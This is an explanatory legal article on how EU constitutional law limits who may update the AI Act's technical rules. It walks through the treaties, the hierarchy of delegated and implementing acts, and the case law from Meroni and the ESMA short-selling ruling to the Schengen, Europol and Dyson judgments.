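# Limits on delegating power to update technical AI rules under EU constitutional law

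## What can be updated in the AI Act, and by whom

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a handful of practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams, requires companies to label some AI-generated content, and places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. Much of this depends on technical details, such as an amount of computation, a list of uses, or a set of engineering standards. These details can become outdated within a year or two, and changing an EU law can easily take as long. The Act therefore lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, and several other bodies fill in or revise parts of the rules without a new law.

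EU constitutional law limits how the AI Act can be updated. The EU has no single document called a constitution, so "constitutional law" here means the founding treaties and the EU courts' judgments interpreting them. These determine who may change which part of a law, and by what kind of act. An update that breaks these rules can be challenged in court, even if it is technically sound.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

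Many disputes in this field concern general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of that part of the Act, defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. "Systemic risk" is specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through everything built on the model. Providers of systemic-risk models have extra duties, including assessing and reducing those risks.

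Capability is hard to measure directly, so the Act also relies on the amount of computation used in training. As the European Commission's *Article 51* sets out, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the state of the art, so somebody has to be able to change this fixed threshold as the technology advances.

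### The institutions

Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (TEU), the European Parliament and the Council together are the EU legislature. EU citizens elect the Parliament directly for five-year terms. The Council consists of one minister from each member state and usually decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

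The Commission proposes laws and oversees their application. Commissioners must be independent of national governments and are collectively accountable to the Parliament. With few exceptions, the legislature can pass laws only on a Commission proposal, so the Parliament cannot rewrite part of the AI Act on its own initiative.

The Court of Justice of the European Union consists of two courts, the Court of Justice and the General Court. Companies that challenge an EU act usually start in the General Court. The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court and answers most of the questions national judges send about whether an EU act is valid.

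Changes to the Act's main text go through the ordinary legislative procedure, set out in Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU). The Commission sends a proposal, and the Parliament adopts a position. If the Council approves that position, the law passes with that wording. If not, a second reading follows, with three months for each side. If they still disagree, a joint committee has six weeks to find a common text, and the Parliament and the Council have six more weeks to vote on it. Article 294 sets no deadline for the first reading, where in practice most of the bargaining takes place.

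### Seven layers of rules

EU law is hierarchical. The European e-Justice Portal's *EU law* distinguishes primary law, meaning the treaties, from the secondary law that the institutions make under them. CVCE's chart *Hierarchy of norms in EU law* (2010) places legislative acts above the Commission's delegated and implementing acts. Secondary law must respect the treaties, and an implementing act must respect the law it implements. The article *Towards a Hierarchy of Legal Acts in the European Union?* (2005) describes this working rule, which still holds although the article predates the current treaties.

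A challenger can contest an update made under the AI Act on the ground that the Commission went further than the Act allowed, or contest the provision that authorised the update on the ground that the treaties did not let the legislature delegate that much power. The second challenge is more damaging because, if it succeeds, the Commission loses the power and cannot use it for later updates.

Delegated acts can amend the text of legislation even though they rank below it. Article 290 TFEU permits this only for "non-essential elements" of a law, and only where the law itself defines the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Implementing acts, under Article 291, have the narrower purpose of setting uniform conditions for carrying out an existing law.

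The table lists the layers from the top down. Nobody has to follow the three kinds of document below the Commission's binding acts, but two of them give legal advantages to companies that do.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can change it | Does it bind? | AI Act example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Parliament and Council; the Commission only where the Act specifically allows it | Yes | Article 5, the list of banned practices |
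| Annexes | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Parliament and Council; for several annexes also the Commission, by delegated act | Yes | Annex III, the list of high-risk uses |
| Delegated acts | Commission | Commission; the Parliament or the Council can block a new act or revoke the power | Yes | An act due by 2 August 2027 on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety laws |
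| Implementing acts | Usually the Commission, under member states' control | Commission, by the same procedure | Yes | Common rules for "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision |
| Guidelines | Commission | Commission | No | Guidelines of 18 July 2025 on the duties of model providers |
| Codes of practice | Outside experts, with industry and others taking part and the Commission convening | The drafters; the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate | No, but a provider can rely on an adequate code to show compliance | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 |
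| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | The standards bodies; the Commission decides whether to cite the result in the Official Journal | No, but following a cited standard brings a presumption of conformity | Standards for high-risk systems, still late in mid-2026 |

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, changes to the AI Act generally require the legislative procedure, but the Commission can adapt some content. It gives two examples, the compute threshold and the Annex III list. The threshold is in an article, and normally only the legislature can change the articles, so a rule's place in the text does not reliably show who can change it.

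Article 97 of the Act, as amended in 2026, lists fourteen provisions under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts. Most concern annexes and the classification of systems and models. Article 5, which bans certain practices, is not on the list, so the Commission cannot add a banned practice by itself. The current text of Article 97 appears in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a web edition of the amending law from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

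The bottom three rows still matter, even though they are marked "No". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* counts four sets of final Commission guidelines between February 2025 and July 2026, plus a draft on classifying high-risk systems. These may be the most useful documents available to a company trying to work out whether it has any duties. Where harmonised standards (the bottom row) are missing, the Commission can instead adopt "common specifications" through an implementing act, which sits higher in the table.

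### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

- 2 February 2025: the definitions and the original bans began to apply.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models began.
- 2 August 2026: enforcement of those duties began, along with most of the remaining rules.
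- 2 December 2027: requirements begin for the high-risk uses in Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: requirements begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Model providers had duties for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risks, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn. These powers make the legality of every technical update more important, because a provider facing a fine has a strong reason to question whether the rule behind it was lawfully made.

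The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the last two dates. Under the original Act, the Annex III requirements would have started on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the regulation as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The recitals (the statement of reasons that opens an EU law) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the postponement to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The legislature therefore had to amend the Act itself, the top layer of the table, because documents from the lower layers were not ready.

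The Omnibus also shows how fast the legislative route can be when the institutions agree. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the law on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. The process took about eight months, which is quick for an EU law, but it still ended only six days before the old high-risk deadline.

Besides moving the dates, the Omnibus changed who controls what:

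- It banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026. Only the legislature could do this, since it meant amending Article 5.
- It gave the Commission new delegated powers, among them the power to limit certain high-risk requirements where other product laws already give equivalent protection.
- It removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act. The recitals explain that the codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need one.
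- It widened the group of AI systems that the AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises in place of national authorities.

The legislature kept the power to change the high-risk timetable. The new dates are in Article 113 of the Act, which is not on the list of delegated powers in the Future of Life Institute's edition. Another postponement would therefore need another law.

### Where the limits come from

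All the limits on updating the Act rest on two treaty provisions. Article 5 TEU sets out the principle of conferral, under which the EU may act only within the powers that the member states have given it in the treaties. Article 13(2) TEU applies the same idea to the EU's institutions, each of which must stay within the powers that the treaties confer on it and follow the procedures they lay down. LexisNexis' *EU Competence Framework* treats this division of powers as another aspect of conferral. Lawyers and judges call it institutional balance, though Article 13(2) does not use that term.

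A delegation that breaches the treaties is unlawful even if all the institutions agree to it. Suppose the Parliament and the Council voted, with the Commission's support, to let the Commission adapt the AI Act "as technology requires". The clause would still conflict with Article 290 because it sets no real bounds on the power. The treaties rank above legislation, and the legislature holds its powers from the member states, so it cannot give them away as it likes.

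This strictness has a practical reason. A legislative act comes with safeguards that the lower layers lack in whole or in part: a directly elected chamber votes on it, the Council must debate and vote in public, and national parliaments see the draft. Moving a decision to a lower layer removes some of that scrutiny, but legislatures delegate because it lets people who know the subject better make the decision, and make it sooner. The case law largely concerns how much scrutiny a legislature may give up for that expertise and speed.

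For the AI Act, the problem breaks down into three questions:

1. What must the legislature decide itself? Article 290 reserves the "essential elements" of an area for legislation. The difficulty lies in telling whether a given threshold or list is one of them.
2. What may the EU entrust to bodies outside the institutions that the treaties name? Private standards organisations and the outside experts who draft codes of practice both shape what companies must do in practice. The starting point here is the Meroni doctrine, a line of case law that began in 1958.
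3. Who may decide inside the Commission? The Act assigns many tasks to the AI Office, but its definitions treat every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commissioners, for their part, must take decisions collectively, so it matters which of them the Office's staff can take alone.

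## The Meroni and short-selling judgments

Specialised agencies do much of the EU's technical work, from certifying aircraft to supervising financial markets. The treaties neither provide for nor rule out creating these agencies, according to *The European Court's Dismissal Of The UK's Challenge* (2014), a client note by the law firm Mayer Brown. The limits on what an agency may do therefore come largely from court judgments. The AI Office is not such an agency because it is part of the Commission, but the same judgments would determine whether the EU could set up a separate AI agency and let it update technical rules.

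### A levy on scrap metal

In the 1950s the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, ran short of ferrous scrap, waste iron and steel that mills melt down to make new steel. Imported scrap cost more than domestic scrap. To stop domestic prices from climbing to the import price, the Community's executive, the High Authority, made steel companies share the cost of the imports through a levy. An earlier arrangement among the companies had proved inadequate, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounted in a related case, and the High Authority replaced it in March 1954.

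The Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers and the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalization Fund, two private-law bodies in Brussels, ran the new scheme and worked out the rate each company had to pay. Meroni, a medium-sized Italian steel business, did not pay, and the High Authority issued two enforceable decisions demanding the money. Meroni asked the Court to annul both.

In *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, Patrin (2021) found from the Court's archived case file that Meroni did not originally complain about delegation. It objected that nobody had told it how the Brussels bodies had calculated the sums, that the scheme discriminated against smaller companies, and that big Italian steel companies dominated those bodies.

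The High Authority brought delegation into the case through its own defence. It argued that it took over the figures from Brussels "without being able to add anything thereto", and that explaining them would mean interfering in another body's powers. On that argument, a company could neither challenge the Brussels bodies directly nor make the High Authority justify their figures. The High Authority later argued instead that the bodies only applied criteria it had already laid down. Patrin thinks Alberto Trabucchi, a law professor who had joined the defence team, was probably behind the change. The judges paid little attention to the new argument and annulled both payment decisions in June 1958.

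### What the Court required in 1958

The Court could have stopped at the lack of reasons. Karl Roemer, the Advocate General (a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide), focused on legal protection and thought a delegation could be lawful if companies kept the safeguards that the treaty gave them. The judges went further. The headings of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the twin judgment in Case 10/56, show that they examined in turn whether the High Authority had delegated powers at all, how the delegation worked in detail, and how far it extended.

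Lawyers usually draw these conditions from the two judgments:

- **An express decision.** Nobody may presume that an institution has delegated a power. The institution has to decide to do so explicitly, as Pelkmans and Simoncini (2014), in *Mellowing Meroni*, summarise the rule.
- **No more power than the delegator has.** Companies could contest the High Authority's own decisions in court, so the High Authority could not give the Brussels bodies a power free of that check.
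- **Clearly defined executive powers only.** A court must be able to review their use strictly, against objective criteria that the delegating authority has set.
- **Supervision.** The delegating institution must keep control over how the other body uses the power. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, includes this among the original conditions.
- **No wide discretion.** The other body may not receive a margin of choice large enough to let it carry out "actual economic policy".

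The last condition has caused most of the later disputes. The Court distinguished delegating a defined task, which leaves responsibility with the delegator, from delegating a discretionary power, which "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate" and causes an "actual transfer of responsibility". Repasi (2014) quotes the passage in full in *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice*, a paper written for a member of the European Parliament.

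If the High Authority had fixed a formula that divided the extra cost of imports by the tonnes of scrap each company bought, a body applying it would have held an executive power, and a judge could have checked the arithmetic. If the body could also choose how much of the import cost to cover, or which companies to spare, it would have been deciding who in the steel industry gained or lost. The two kinds of power are harder to tell apart in practice. Patrin observes that setting a contribution rate can look technical, but a great deal of money was at stake for the companies paying it.

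The Court justified these limits by the "balance of powers" in the Community's structure, which it treated as a fundamental guarantee for the companies subject to the treaty. A company knew which institutions could make decisions about it and what each could do. Giving discretion to another body would have made that guarantee meaningless. The principle of institutional balance originated in this argument, which neither party had raised.

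### Romano and acts with the force of law

The Court seemed to add another limit in *Romano* (Case 98/80, 1981). It held that an administrative commission with no basis in the treaty of the time could not adopt "acts having the force of law". Simoncini takes this to mean that agencies could adopt only non-binding decisions.

*Romano* concerned the legal form of an agency's act rather than the discretion behind it, which was the issue in *Meroni*. On a strict reading, an agency with almost no discretion would still breach *Romano* by issuing a binding rule for a whole industry. Part of the Court's concern was that such acts might escape judicial review, according to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014). That concern lost much of its force in 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty expressly allowed the EU courts to review agencies' acts.

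### What ESMA could do under Article 28

The Court confirmed in the 2000s that *Meroni* still applied, but said little about what it meant for modern agencies. It gave a fuller answer in 2014, in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12). The case concerned the powers of an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), over short selling. A short seller sells shares or other securities that it does not own, hoping to profit when their price falls. In a crisis, heavy short selling can push prices down further.

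After the financial crisis, the EU adopted Regulation 236/2012 to harmonise the rules on short selling. Article 28 let ESMA prohibit short sales and similar transactions or impose conditions on them. ESMA could also require traders to report or publish their net short positions, meaning the size of their bets on a fall in price. These measures bound market participants directly, across national borders. The United Kingdom, which had opposed Article 28 during the legislative process, asked the Court in May 2012 to annul it on four grounds.

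### The plea that ESMA had too much discretion

The United Kingdom's main argument rested on *Meroni*. According to Mayer Brown, the UK argued that deciding when to act required a large measure of discretion, and that ESMA could then choose among measures and exceptions with significant consequences for economic policy. The UK also argued that the factors ESMA had to weigh were highly subjective, and that ESMA had broad freedom in applying its policy to a particular case.

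The Court applied *Meroni* and rejected the plea. It first distinguished the facts: the scrap bodies were private entities, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA. It also found that Article 28 gave ESMA no power beyond the limits of its founding regulation. Then it went through the restrictions on how ESMA could act, which the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), a press release, summarises:

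- There had to be a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the EU's financial system, with cross-border implications.
- National authorities had to have taken no measures, or measures that did not deal with the threat adequately.
- ESMA had to consider how far its measure would address the threat or help national authorities monitor it.
- The measure could not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, where firms move business to escape a rule, or harm market efficiency out of proportion to its benefits.
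- ESMA had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over the financial system as a whole, and notify the national authorities concerned.
- ESMA had to review each measure at least every three months, so its measures could only be temporary.
- The Commission could adopt delegated acts specifying what counted as a threat.

ESMA could also take only a narrow range of measures. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes the Court's finding that the two kinds available were "strictly confined" to those in ESMA's founding regulation. The Court concluded that the powers were precisely delineated and that judges could review their use against the legislature's objectives, as *Meroni* required.

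Mayer Brown was not convinced, arguing that the conditions list what ESMA must assess but give no criteria for assessing it. The Commission's delegated act did not solve this, because it covered events that "could reasonably be expected to lead to" serious financial problems, which is itself a matter of judgment. This is a fair criticism of how strictly the Court applied its test. The conditions restrict when ESMA can act and for how long, but they are much less useful for deciding whether a particular ban would do more good than harm.

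### The plea that ESMA could not make general rules

The United Kingdom relied on *Romano* to argue that an agency could not adopt measures of general application with the force of law. A ban on short selling a certain share is such a measure because it applies to anyone who might trade in it. A capability threshold for AI models is also such a measure because it would apply to every provider.

The Court based its answer on the treaty text. Under Article 263 TFEU, the EU courts review agency acts that have legal effects on others. Article 277 lets a party in a case argue that an act of general application is unlawful, and it expressly includes acts adopted by a "body, office or agency". The Court reasoned that these provisions would make little sense if agencies could not adopt general acts.

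Commentators disagree about what remains of *Romano*. Repasi holds that the Lisbon Treaty overruled it, and *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2015), a case comment, concludes that the Court superseded it. European Law Blog instead presents the delegation as compatible with *Romano*, because ESMA received only clearly defined executive powers. The disagreement has little practical effect for an agency like ESMA, which can adopt binding general rules on any of these readings if it meets the *Meroni* conditions.

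### The plea that only the Commission could receive the power

Article 290 TFEU, on delegated acts, mentions only the Commission. Article 291, on implementing acts, mentions the Commission and, in some cases, the Council. The United Kingdom argued that these articles were the only basis for delegating power at EU level, which would have ruled out delegating power to agencies.

Niilo Jääskinen, the Advocate General in this case, said that agencies could not adopt delegated acts, because these can change the content of legislation. But he said they could hold implementing powers under Article 291, as a "midway solution" between the EU's institutions and the member states.

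The Court rejected the plea on different grounds. It accepted that ESMA's power did not match any of the situations in Articles 290 and 291, and that no treaty provision expressly allows agencies to be given powers. But Articles 263, 265 (failures to act), 267 (questions from national courts) and 277 all provide for judicial review of agencies, which presupposes that agencies can have powers to review. The Court also read Article 28 together with the other rules that allowed national authorities and ESMA to respond to financial instability. It concluded that, in that context and in a field that required specific technical expertise, the power did not undermine Articles 290 and 291.

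European Law Blog sums this up by saying that the two articles are not a "closed system". Repasi explains that member states normally carry out EU law, and that Article 291 applies where the EU takes on that role to make the results uniform. The article does not apply where the legislature gives an agency a task of its own in clearly defined cases.

The short-selling judgment does not clearly support letting an agency update legislation. ESMA could forbid transactions under Regulation 236/2012, but it could not amend the regulation. A power to change a number in the text of a law looks much more like a power to adopt delegated acts, and the Court did not say that an agency could have that power.

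### The plea that the EU had used the wrong treaty article

The EU had adopted Article 28 under Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. Article 114 is also one of the two legal bases of the AI Act. The United Kingdom argued that it did not cover binding individual decisions addressed to private parties.

Jääskinen advised the Court to annul Article 28 on this ground alone, though for a somewhat different reason. When ESMA intervened, it replaced a national authority's decision with its own, which he did not regard as harmonisation. He thought the right basis was Article 352, which requires every member state to agree. If the Court had followed his advice, a single government could have blocked any similar power.

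The Court held that the legislature may choose its method of harmonisation, especially in technically complex fields, and may delegate implementation to an agency when the measures depend on professional expertise and a quick response. Harmonising general laws may not be enough to keep a market unified, so Article 114 can also cover measures aimed at particular products or market participants. The Court stressed that ESMA would act as a last resort and in very specific circumstances. Mayer Brown complained that the judges never directly addressed Jääskinen's argument.

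### Banco Popular and the need for endorsement

Ten years later the Court considered a power that involved more discretion. On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank announced that Banco Popular Español, Spain's sixth-largest banking group, was failing or likely to fail. The next day the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, adopted a scheme transferring the bank to Banco Santander for one euro. The Commission approved the scheme in less than an hour. Shareholders and creditors sued, arguing that the SRB had made the real decision and the Commission had rubber-stamped it.

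In 2022 the General Court found no breach of *Meroni*. According to Simoncini, the court assigned the technical work to the SRB and the discretionary choices to the Commission. In the court's view, the Commission could make an informed decision because it had taken part informally while the SRB prepared the scheme. But the court also held that investors could challenge the SRB's decision without suing the Commission.

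The Court of Justice overturned that last point in *Commission v SRB* (C-551/22 P, 2024). The SRB had to establish that the conditions for resolving the bank were met and choose the resolution tools. Both steps involved discretion, and the Court found this discretion "inextricably linked" to the technical assessment. The SRB's decision was therefore only preparatory, and investors had to challenge the Commission's endorsement.

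The need for the Commission's endorsement follows from the concern in *Meroni* about responsibility. Closing a bank means balancing aims that can conflict, such as financial stability and the interests of investors. If the SRB's scheme took effect without this endorsement, an agency would be responsible for that balance. With it, an institution named in the treaties takes responsibility, and investors know whom to sue. The Court also found that objective criteria and conditions limited the SRB's own powers, so it did not treat endorsement as a substitute for legal limits.

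Simoncini's account includes two criticisms that bear on how much judgment an endorsement must involve. Merijn Chamon, a specialist on EU agencies, points out that the High Authority had an observer with a veto at the Brussels scrap bodies, but this did not save the levy. Filipe Brito Bastos objects that the General Court let the Commission rely on the SRB's reasons instead of giving its own. Without separate reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission used its judgment or just signed.

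### How much of the doctrine is left

Simoncini argues that these developments have eroded *Meroni*, both in practice and in law. In practice, agencies draft technical standards that the Commission then adopts under a procedure that leaves it little room to depart from the draft. Agencies also issue guidelines that companies find hard to ignore. In law, the Court accepted in 2014 that an agency could have some discretion, and in 2022 the General Court treated the Commission's participation as an alternative to strict conditions. Mayer Brown went further, writing that the 2014 judgment seemed to deprive *Meroni* "of all real effect".

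How far the *Meroni* limit has eroded depends partly on what the judgment prohibited. Before 2014, many lawyers thought it ruled out any discretion for agencies. Its best-known passage is narrower. It contrasts clearly defined powers with a *wide* margin of discretion and does not cover the cases in between. On that wording, the 2014 judgment filled a gap. But in another passage, which Mayer Brown quotes, the Court objects to delegating "a discretionary power" to bodies outside the treaty, without limiting the objection to wide discretion. On that wording, the 2014 judgment loosened the rule.

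The Court did not abandon the *Meroni* rule, however. In 2014 it upheld ESMA's power because that power met the *Meroni* conditions. In 2024 it said that the broad discretion *Meroni* concerns relates to "the fundamental issues of the policy area concerned". It also reduced the legal weight of the SRB's decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a steady erosion of the doctrine. Pelkmans and Simoncini, who welcomed a milder doctrine in 2014, thought that discarding it would be "most undesirable".

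Others continue to treat *Meroni* as a barrier to delegating political discretion. *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion* (Palumbo, 2025) applies the judgment to the AI Act, together with the case law on Article 290. It defines political discretion as including decisions about contested public values, and holds that only the legislature may make some of these decisions. Palumbo argues that the Act describes systemic risk so vaguely, in terms such as "society as a whole", that the companies assessing it and the Commission supervising them make choices that belong to the legislature.

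The 2024 judgment supports Palumbo's starting point because it also connects the limit with fundamental policy questions. It is less certain that *Meroni* applies to model providers. The scrap bodies set charges that other companies had to pay, whereas a provider assesses its own product and the Commission can overrule it. A court might well see that as a duty placed on the provider rather than a power delegated to it. The argument is stronger against the Commission, but Article 290 matters more there than *Meroni* because the Commission is an institution named in the treaties.

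So the two readings can both be largely right. The Court has accepted bounded technical discretion, and it did not let an agency settle a fundamental policy question alone in either judgment. It is still unclear how to tell technical discretion from policy choice. Simoncini wants the Court to drop the distinction, because complex technical assessments often involve value judgments. She would ask instead whether the legislature had already set the priorities and made the policy choices.

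### A checklist for an AI agency

Suppose the EU created a European AI Measurement Agency, an invented body, and asked it to decide how capable a general-purpose model must be before the systemic-risk duties apply. The judgments suggest these checks:

1. **Has the legislature granted the power expressly, under a suitable treaty article?** The agency could not infer it from a general task such as advising on AI. Article 114 would probably be suitable, because the agency would be implementing harmonised rules in a technical field.
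2. **Is it an EU body whose acts the courts can review?** An agency created by regulation would pass. A private testing laboratory would be much closer to the scrap bodies, and private standards organisations raise a similar problem.
3. **Does the agency stay clear of amending the law?** Changing the compute threshold in Article 51 would mean amending legislation. The legislature would do better to let the agency set its threshold in a separate act. Even then, a challenger could say that the agency was supplementing the Act, which Article 290 also covers.
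4. **Do objective criteria limit the agency's choice?** The law could specify which capabilities count, which kinds of test to use and which models to compare. A judge could then check the agency's result.
5. **Are there procedural limits?** Duties to consult, give reasons and review the threshold regularly would help. A permanent threshold would still differ from ESMA's temporary measures. Repasi argues that the Court's reasoning does not depend on an emergency, but a challenger would certainly raise the difference.
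6. **Has the legislature made the policy choice itself?** The agency may measure how capable models are. It should not decide how much risk society ought to accept.
7. **If real discretion remains, does an institution take responsibility for it?** After *Commission v SRB*, the safer design is for the agency to propose a threshold and the Commission to adopt it, giving its own reasons.

The wording of the agency's task could decide the case. An instruction to find the score that the most advanced models reach on specified tests and update it every year would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. An instruction to set the threshold "where the risks become unacceptable" would probably be struck down unless an institution made the final decision, because no court could check the answer without first deciding how much risk is too much.

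## The essential elements that only the legislature may decide

The *Meroni* conditions limit what the EU can delegate to agencies and private bodies. When the legislature delegates to the Commission, the main limit is Article 290(1) TFEU. It allows a legislative act to empower the Commission to adopt "non-legislative acts of general application to supplement or amend certain non ..." of that act. The legislative act must set the bounds of this power. The article also provides that "the essential elements of an area shall be reserved for the legislative act", so the legislature may not delegate them.

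The treaty does not define "essential". The EU courts have developed a test through disputes over border patrols, vacuum cleaners, diesel cars and nuclear power. These cases are the best guide to which parts of the AI Act the Commission could lawfully change. Successful challenges have mostly been to the measure itself rather than the clause that authorised it.

### The early test

The idea that the legislature must decide the essential elements is older than Article 290. In *Köster* (Case 25/70, 1970), a German grain trader had lost a deposit because it did not use a trading licence in time. It argued that the Commission had no power to create the deposit scheme, since the treaty of the time required the Council to adopt agricultural rules after consulting the Parliament. The Court of Justice held that the Council had to follow that procedure only for the "basic elements" of the matter,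 and that the Commission could work out the details.

In *Germany v Commission* (C-240/90, 1992), the Court interpreted "essential" narrowly. The Commission had introduced two penalties for sheep and goat farmers who made incorrect claims for EU payments: a surcharge on the money they had to repay and exclusion from the scheme for a year. Germany argued that only the Council could create such penalties, but the Court disagreed. It treated as essential only provisions that gave concrete shape to the "fundamental guidelines" of a policy, and the penalties merely protected the money spent on a policy the Council had already chosen.

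According to the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012), a note by its Legal Service, the legislature could in practice define broad policy objectives, and the Court did not check how it did so. The Commission could then adopt any measure necessary or appropriate for carrying out the law, provided that the measure did not contradict it.

### The sea-border rules

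The Court tightened the test in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10) in 2012. The case concerned the Schengen Borders Code, the EU law governing the external borders of the passport-free Schengen area. The Code required border guards to patrol, prevent unauthorised crossings and apprehend people who had crossed illegally. It also allowed "additional measures governing surveillance", as long as these only supplemented its non-essential elements.

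In April 2010 the Council used that clause to adopt rules for joint sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012), guards who reasonably suspected that a ship was carrying people who meant to avoid border checks could stop, board and search it, question and apprehend the people on board, seize the ship, order it to change course, or hand the ship or its passengers over to a non-EU country. Separate "guidelines" dealt with rescues. Unless an operation's plan specified otherwise, guards were to give priority to landing people in the country their ship had left.

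The Parliament did not object to the aims of these rules, but it argued that they belonged in legislation. The Council said the Parliament could no longer sue because it had not used its right to oppose the draft. The Court rejected this argument because scrutiny before adoption cannot replace review by a court. Likewise, a court should still be able to annul a delegated act under the AI Act if neither the Parliament nor the Council blocks it.

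The Council also argued that the legislature could decide for itself which elements were essential. If the Court had accepted that, Article 290 would have little force, because delegating a matter would be enough to show that it was non-essential. The Court instead required the decision to be based on "objective factors amenable to judicial review", and said that judges must take account of the characteristics of the field concerned.

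The Court then looked at how much the legislature had decided. The Code described guards' duties only "in an abstract manner". It listed apprehending people as an aim of surveillance, but did not specify what guards could do to the people and ships they stopped. The Council claimed that its rules created no new powers and mostly reflected international maritime law. Its Legal Service later observed that the Court had not dealt with this argument.

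The Court gave two reasons why only the legislature could adopt the rules:

- **They required someone to weigh conflicting interests.** Depending on the political choices behind them, the rules could oblige guards to use force, let them use it only with authorisation, or forbid it. Boarding a ship could also interfere with the sovereign rights of the country whose flag it flew. The Court called the rules "a major development" in the system.
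- **They allowed serious interference with fundamental rights.** Guards could stop people, seize their vessels and take them somewhere against their will. The Court held that interference on this scale required the legislature's involvement.

The Court treated the rescue rules as binding, even though they were labelled "non-binding guidelines", because they formed part of the operational plan for each patrol and participants had to comply with that plan. It annulled the whole decision but kept its effects in place until new rules could replace it. The Parliament and the Council adopted a regulation on sea patrols in 2014.

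The Council of the European Union's lawyers expected the judgment to apply well beyond border control and to narrow future delegations. They read it to mean that the legislature could no longer just set broad objectives. In their view, it now had to examine whether a measure would involve conflicting interests or affect fundamental rights, make any political choices itself, and write the law so that a court could check that it had done so.

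### Europol and the choices already made

Taken literally, the 2012 test would reserve a great many decisions for the legislature. Setting a safety limit for a food additive, for example, involves weighing consumers' health against producers' costs, and the Commission sets many such limits. A second case between the Parliament and the Council, on Europol (C-363/14, 2015), helps explain why most of them are lawful.

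The Council added countries to the list of non-EU states and organisations with which Europol, the EU's police agency, was to conclude cooperation agreements. Such agreements could lead to Europol sending personal data abroad, so the Parliament argued that choosing the countries was an essential element.

The Court restated its two reasons from 2012 as alternatives. An element is essential if adopting it either requires political choices that involve weighing conflicting interests or could allow an interference with fundamental rights serious enough to require the legislature's involvement. The Court did not accept that the list was essential on either ground. The underlying law already allowed Europol to cooperate with non-EU countries and set conditions for transferring personal data. Adding a country to the list let Europol start working towards an agreement, but did not allow it to transfer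 any data.

The sea-border decision and the Europol list were both sensitive and touched on fundamental rights, but they differed in how much the legislature had left undecided and in what each measure allowed. The sea-border decision gave guards powers that the Code had never described, whereas the Europol list applied a policy whose main choices the legislature had already made in law. Simoncini proposed a similar test for agencies.

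### An empty vacuum cleaner

Neither of those disputes was about measurement. *Dyson* was, and it shows how a choice of test method can breach Article 290.

An EU directive from 2010 required labels telling shoppers how much energy household products consume "during use". It left the details for each product to the Commission, which adopted a delegated regulation for vacuum cleaners in 2013. The regulation required laboratories to test the machines with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, argued that this misled consumers, since a cleaner that loses suction as it fills up can still do well when tested empty.

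The General Court dismissed Dyson's action in 2015, accepting the Commission's doubts about whether different laboratories could get consistent results from vacuum cleaners containing dust. In 2017 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside (C-44/16 P). It applied the 2012 test under Article 290 and found that the legislature had made an essential choice to inform consumers how efficient a product is during use. The Commission therefore had to choose a method that came as close as possible to actual conditions of use, with the dust container filled to some level, and that still gave scientifically valid and accurate results.

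When the case returned to the General Court (T-544/13 RENV, 2018), the court rejected the Commission's method because it required testing vacuum cleaners with an empty container. The method had to test a filled one, however reproducible the results from an empty one were. The court annulled the whole regulation because the rest of the label depended on the test, so vacuum cleaners lost their EU energy label.

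The Commission lost because its test method went against a choice the legislature had made, not because choosing a test method is political. It could still have decided how much dust to use, what kind, and how to measure the result. In this kind of case, the essential element is a choice already fixed in the law, and the court asks whether the technical measure departs from it.

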